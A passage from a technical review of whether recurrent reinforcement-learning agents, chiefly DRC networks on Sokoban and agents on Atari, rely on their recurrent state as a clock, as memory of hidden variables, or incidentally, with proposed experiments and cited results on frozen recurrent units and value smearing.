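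This applies only if the training algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. For tasks where the limit is only a training convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the critic's estimate for the last state when time runs out, as if the episode had continued. The agent's objective then no longer depends on the remaining time.

A direct test would add the remaining time to the observation. Pardo and colleagues gave it to their agents as a number between −1 and 1. Experimenters could train DRC(3,3) on Sokoban with and without this number, and with and without carry-over. If the recurrent state mainly serves as a clock, both reliance and benefit should fall sharply when the agent can see the time. The fall in benefit would be better evidence, because an agent might keep relying on its own count even when it no longer needs one.

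Another test would take less compute because it needs no retraining. Experimenters could swap recurrent states between two episodes that reached the same board after the same number of steps. Both states would contain the same step count, so any change in the agent's later moves would have to come from some other difference between them.

### Speeds, frame stacks and sticky actions

Atari games have hidden variables other than the time. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so researchers usually give the agent a stack of the last four frames it observed. If the agent chooses an action every four emulator frames, the stack covers about a quarter of a second. That is long enough to estimate a ball's speed but too short to show an object that left the screen earlier.

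*Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber, 2023) says that researchers consider many Atari games fully observable with four frames, with exceptions such as Solaris. Yet in some games, recurrent agents outperform feedforward agents even when both receive the same four frames. The frames may leave something out, or the recurrent agents may benefit from carrying computation forward. Higher scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

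Whether an agent needs memory can depend on small details of a game, as two similar maze games show. In Chaser, a power pellet works for a limited time, and Irie and colleagues say that the agent has to do some counting to make full use of it. Recurrent agents have a clear advantage there. In the MiniPacman game that Guez and colleagues used, the ghosts turn yellow when the player can eat them and gradually return to red through orange, so the image roughly shows how much time is left. DRC(3,3) still learned faster and scored better than the ResNets in the same study, so a hidden timer probably doesn't explain its advantage.

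Some versions of Atari also use sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the agent's new choice. The next frame then depends partly on the previous action, which the current frame may not show, so the task is no longer fully observed.

But the hidden action doesn't necessarily change what the agent should do. Let $b$ be the last action the environment executed and $q$ the probability that it repeats it. Let $G(x,e)$ be the expected return if the environment executes action $e$ in state $x$ and the agent then plays as well as possible. The value of choosing $a$ is

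$$Q\big((x,b),a\big)=(1-q)\,G(x,a)+q\,G(x,b).$$

Only the first term depends on the agent's choice, so the same action is best whatever $b$ was. The previous action does affect the expected reward, so memory would again help the critic more than the actor.

This result assumes that the picture shows everything else and that the environment determines once per choice whether to repeat the previous action. If each choice lasts four frames and the environment can repeat on any of them, the old action may run for a frame or two before the new one starts. The best choice can then depend on where the old action takes the agent. To test whether this explains an agent's reliance on its recurrent state, experimenters could retrain the agent with the last executed action added to its input.

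### Information lost inside the network

Even if the observation contains everything the agent needs, the encoder, which processes it first, may lose some of it. If the encoder turns two boards with different best moves into the same numbers, no later layer can distinguish them. For those layers, the task is then partly observed, and the recurrent state might help by combining what the encoder preserved from several observations.

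It is more plausible that the state tracks hidden variables in Atari than in Sokoban. Guez and colleagues' Atari encoder reduces each picture from 100,800 numbers to 4,480, so it could lose a small moving object. In the Sokoban replication, each square is a single pixel with three colour values, and the encoder turns the board's 300 numbers into 3,200, so it has room to keep them all. Every layer also receives the encoded picture again at every tick, so the network doesn't have to store it in its state.

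Lost information also doesn't easily explain the gain from thinking steps. The encoder has no memory or randomness, so it produces the same output each time it receives the same picture. If it lost the position of a box the first time, six more copies of the picture would not recover it. The later layers can, however, keep processing what the encoder preserved.

The flat LSTM in the original Sokoban experiments is more likely to suffer from lost information, because it compresses the encoded picture so heavily. It was also the recurrent network that thinking steps did not help.

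Experimenters could check for this kind of loss by training a separate network to reconstruct the board from the encoder's output. A large network would be better than a linear probe, which may miss information that is present but hard to read. If the network reconstructed every board correctly, any remaining difficulty for the agent's later layers would be computational. Experimenters could also bypass the encoder by giving those layers an exact label for each square, retrain the agent, and check whether it relied less on its state.

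### What an untrained network remembers

It is easy to imagine a recurrent network using its state incidentally, because it has access to traces of the last few pictures before it learns anything. Taufeeque and colleagues add 1 to the input of each forget gate at initialisation. If nothing else affected the gate, it would keep about 73% of a memory cell's contents at each tick. With three ticks per step, DRC(3,3) would keep 39% after one environment step, 15% after two and 1% after five.

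Other recurrent networks can remember for much longer without training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent units with fixed random weights. They trained the layers that read the units' outputs, including a small "mixer" layer after each unit, and an image encoder where the task needed one. They compared these frozen units with trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) and linear recurrent units (LRUs). With one training method, they trained only 0.33 million of the frozen GRU agent's 1.12 million weights.

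In the simplest task, the agent sees a one-bit cue at the first step, then only zeros until it has to report the cue. A memoryless agent can only guess. Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each agent at each delay. The other tasks were 18 settings of small memory games, seven robot-control settings that hid either positions or velocities, and four games observed as images.

| Measure | Frozen LRU | Trained LRU | Frozen GRU | Trained GRU |
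| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest delay with perfect recall | 256 steps | 512 steps | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| Small memory games, return | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.44 |
| Robot control, return | 791.8 | 831.9 | 772.9 | 842.8 |
| Picture games, return | 0.694 | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.676 |

The frozen networks performed nearly as well as the trained ones, and sometimes better. An LRU keeps a trace of its input by multiplying each part of its state by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.982, about 58% of a cue remains after 30 steps, the length of a typical Sokoban solution, and about 1% after 256. The trained layers can amplify what is left, and in the small memory games, training the mixers raised the frozen LRU's return from 0.392 to 0.464.

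But all of these tasks hid information, so the agents were rewarded for learning to read their recurrent state. The results show that an agent can have useful memory without training its recurrent weights, but not that it would use that memory when the current observation is enough.

Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen LSTMs learned to time intervals, while agents with other frozen recurrent networks failed at exact counting. An untrained state might therefore give a Sokoban agent a rough sense of elapsed time, though probably not an exact step count.

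### How training can spread reliance over the past

An agent can start using old information even if it gains nothing by doing so, because old and new information are often the same. For example, the walls in Sokoban never move, so a trace of an earlier picture may contain as much information about them as the current picture.

Suppose a network has to output a number $x$ that it can read from the current picture, and its state contains an exact copy, $h=x$. The network outputs $w_1x+w_2h$, and both weights start at zero. The two weights always receive the same gradient, so they grow together and stop at one half each. The trained network's output falls by half if an experimenter removes the state, so the network relies on the copy even though a memoryless solution with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$ would be just as accurate.

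Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, would make this worse, because the memoryless solution has a penalty of 1 and the shared solution has a penalty of 0.5.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found this kind of dependence on the past in fully observed games. They built each game in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it, and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. They then measured how sensitive the agent's value estimates at step $n$ were to each earlier observation $o_t$:

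$$\delta(t)=\frac{\sum_a\lVert\nabla_{o_t}Q(\hat s_n,a)\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a\lVert\nabla_{o_i}Q(\hat s_n,a)\rVert_1}.$$

Here $\hat s_n$ is the memory's output at step $n$, and $\delta(t)$ is the share of the total sensitivity that comes from the observation at step $t$. In the fully observed versions, the latest observation is enough, so Wang and colleagues expected all of the sensitivity to fall in the last third of each episode, but it was spread across the whole episode for every kind of memory. They call this "value smearing" and treat it as a fault in how agents learn to assign value.

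Their expectation accounts for information but not computation. A Sokoban agent still following a route it worked out ten steps ago would also be sensitive to old pictures, for a good reason. The result is more convincing in a game such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and has no long route to remember. Even there, a change that shifts the values of all actions equally doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

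Wang and colleagues also define "Memory Bias" as the return of an agent with memory minus that of an agent without it on the fully observed version. This measures the benefit of memory, except that the two agents may also differ in size. In the two games where they varied memory size, larger memories tended to lower this difference, although they helped when the game hid information. Using memory can also do harm, because unusual observations sometimes contaminated the recurrent state and disturbed the agent's choices long afterwards.

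Training could discourage this by charging the agent for using its state. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be a second policy that learns to imitate the agent from the current observation alone. The agent would then maximise

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,s)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the price. An agent would pay this price only where its state raises the return by more than the charge. If a small charge removed most of the agent's reliance and its solve rate stayed the same, that reliance was incidental. Nobody seems to have trained a Sokoban agent in this way.

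### What the rival accounts can explain in Sokoban

The table shows which of the earlier Sokoban findings each account could explain.

| Finding | Step counter | Incidental use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a box's planned direction often redirects it | No | Yes |
| Erasing older plan contents lowers the solve rate | No | Yes |
| The agent sometimes keeps an old route after a wall disappears | No | Yes |
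| Thinking steps raise the solve rate | No | Only if the agent starts badly without them |
| The agent paces early in a level | No | Not easily |

A step counter contains no directions for individual boxes, so it can't explain the edits or the stored plans. Thinking steps would only make its count wrong, because it would include steps in which nothing happened on the board.

Incidental use is harder to dismiss. It can explain the results of any experiment that only damages or changes the state, because a network can depend on a plan in its state even if it could have learned to recompute that plan at every step. It might also explain the gain from thinking steps, if an agent trained with carry-over acts badly from a blank state. Thinking steps would then correct a weakness that an agent trained with resets might not have.

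For DRC(3,3), the levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions, which suggests that the agent was doing more work on them. If a bad start were the whole explanation, the agent should have needed about the same number of thinking steps on every level. DRC(1,1) did not show this link between thinking steps and solution length, so a bad start remains a possible explanation for the smaller network.

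Pacing is stronger evidence against purely incidental use of the state. An agent can rely on a redundant copy of the board without losing reward, so training doesn't push it to stop. But pacing lowers reward, and training should remove it unless it also benefits the agent.

The same network can benefit from using its state on some levels but not on others. The small agent trained with resets showed that most easy levels don't require carried state. But a DRC with carry-over uses the same weights to store and extend plans on every level, so it may depend on its state even where a memoryless agent would do just as well.
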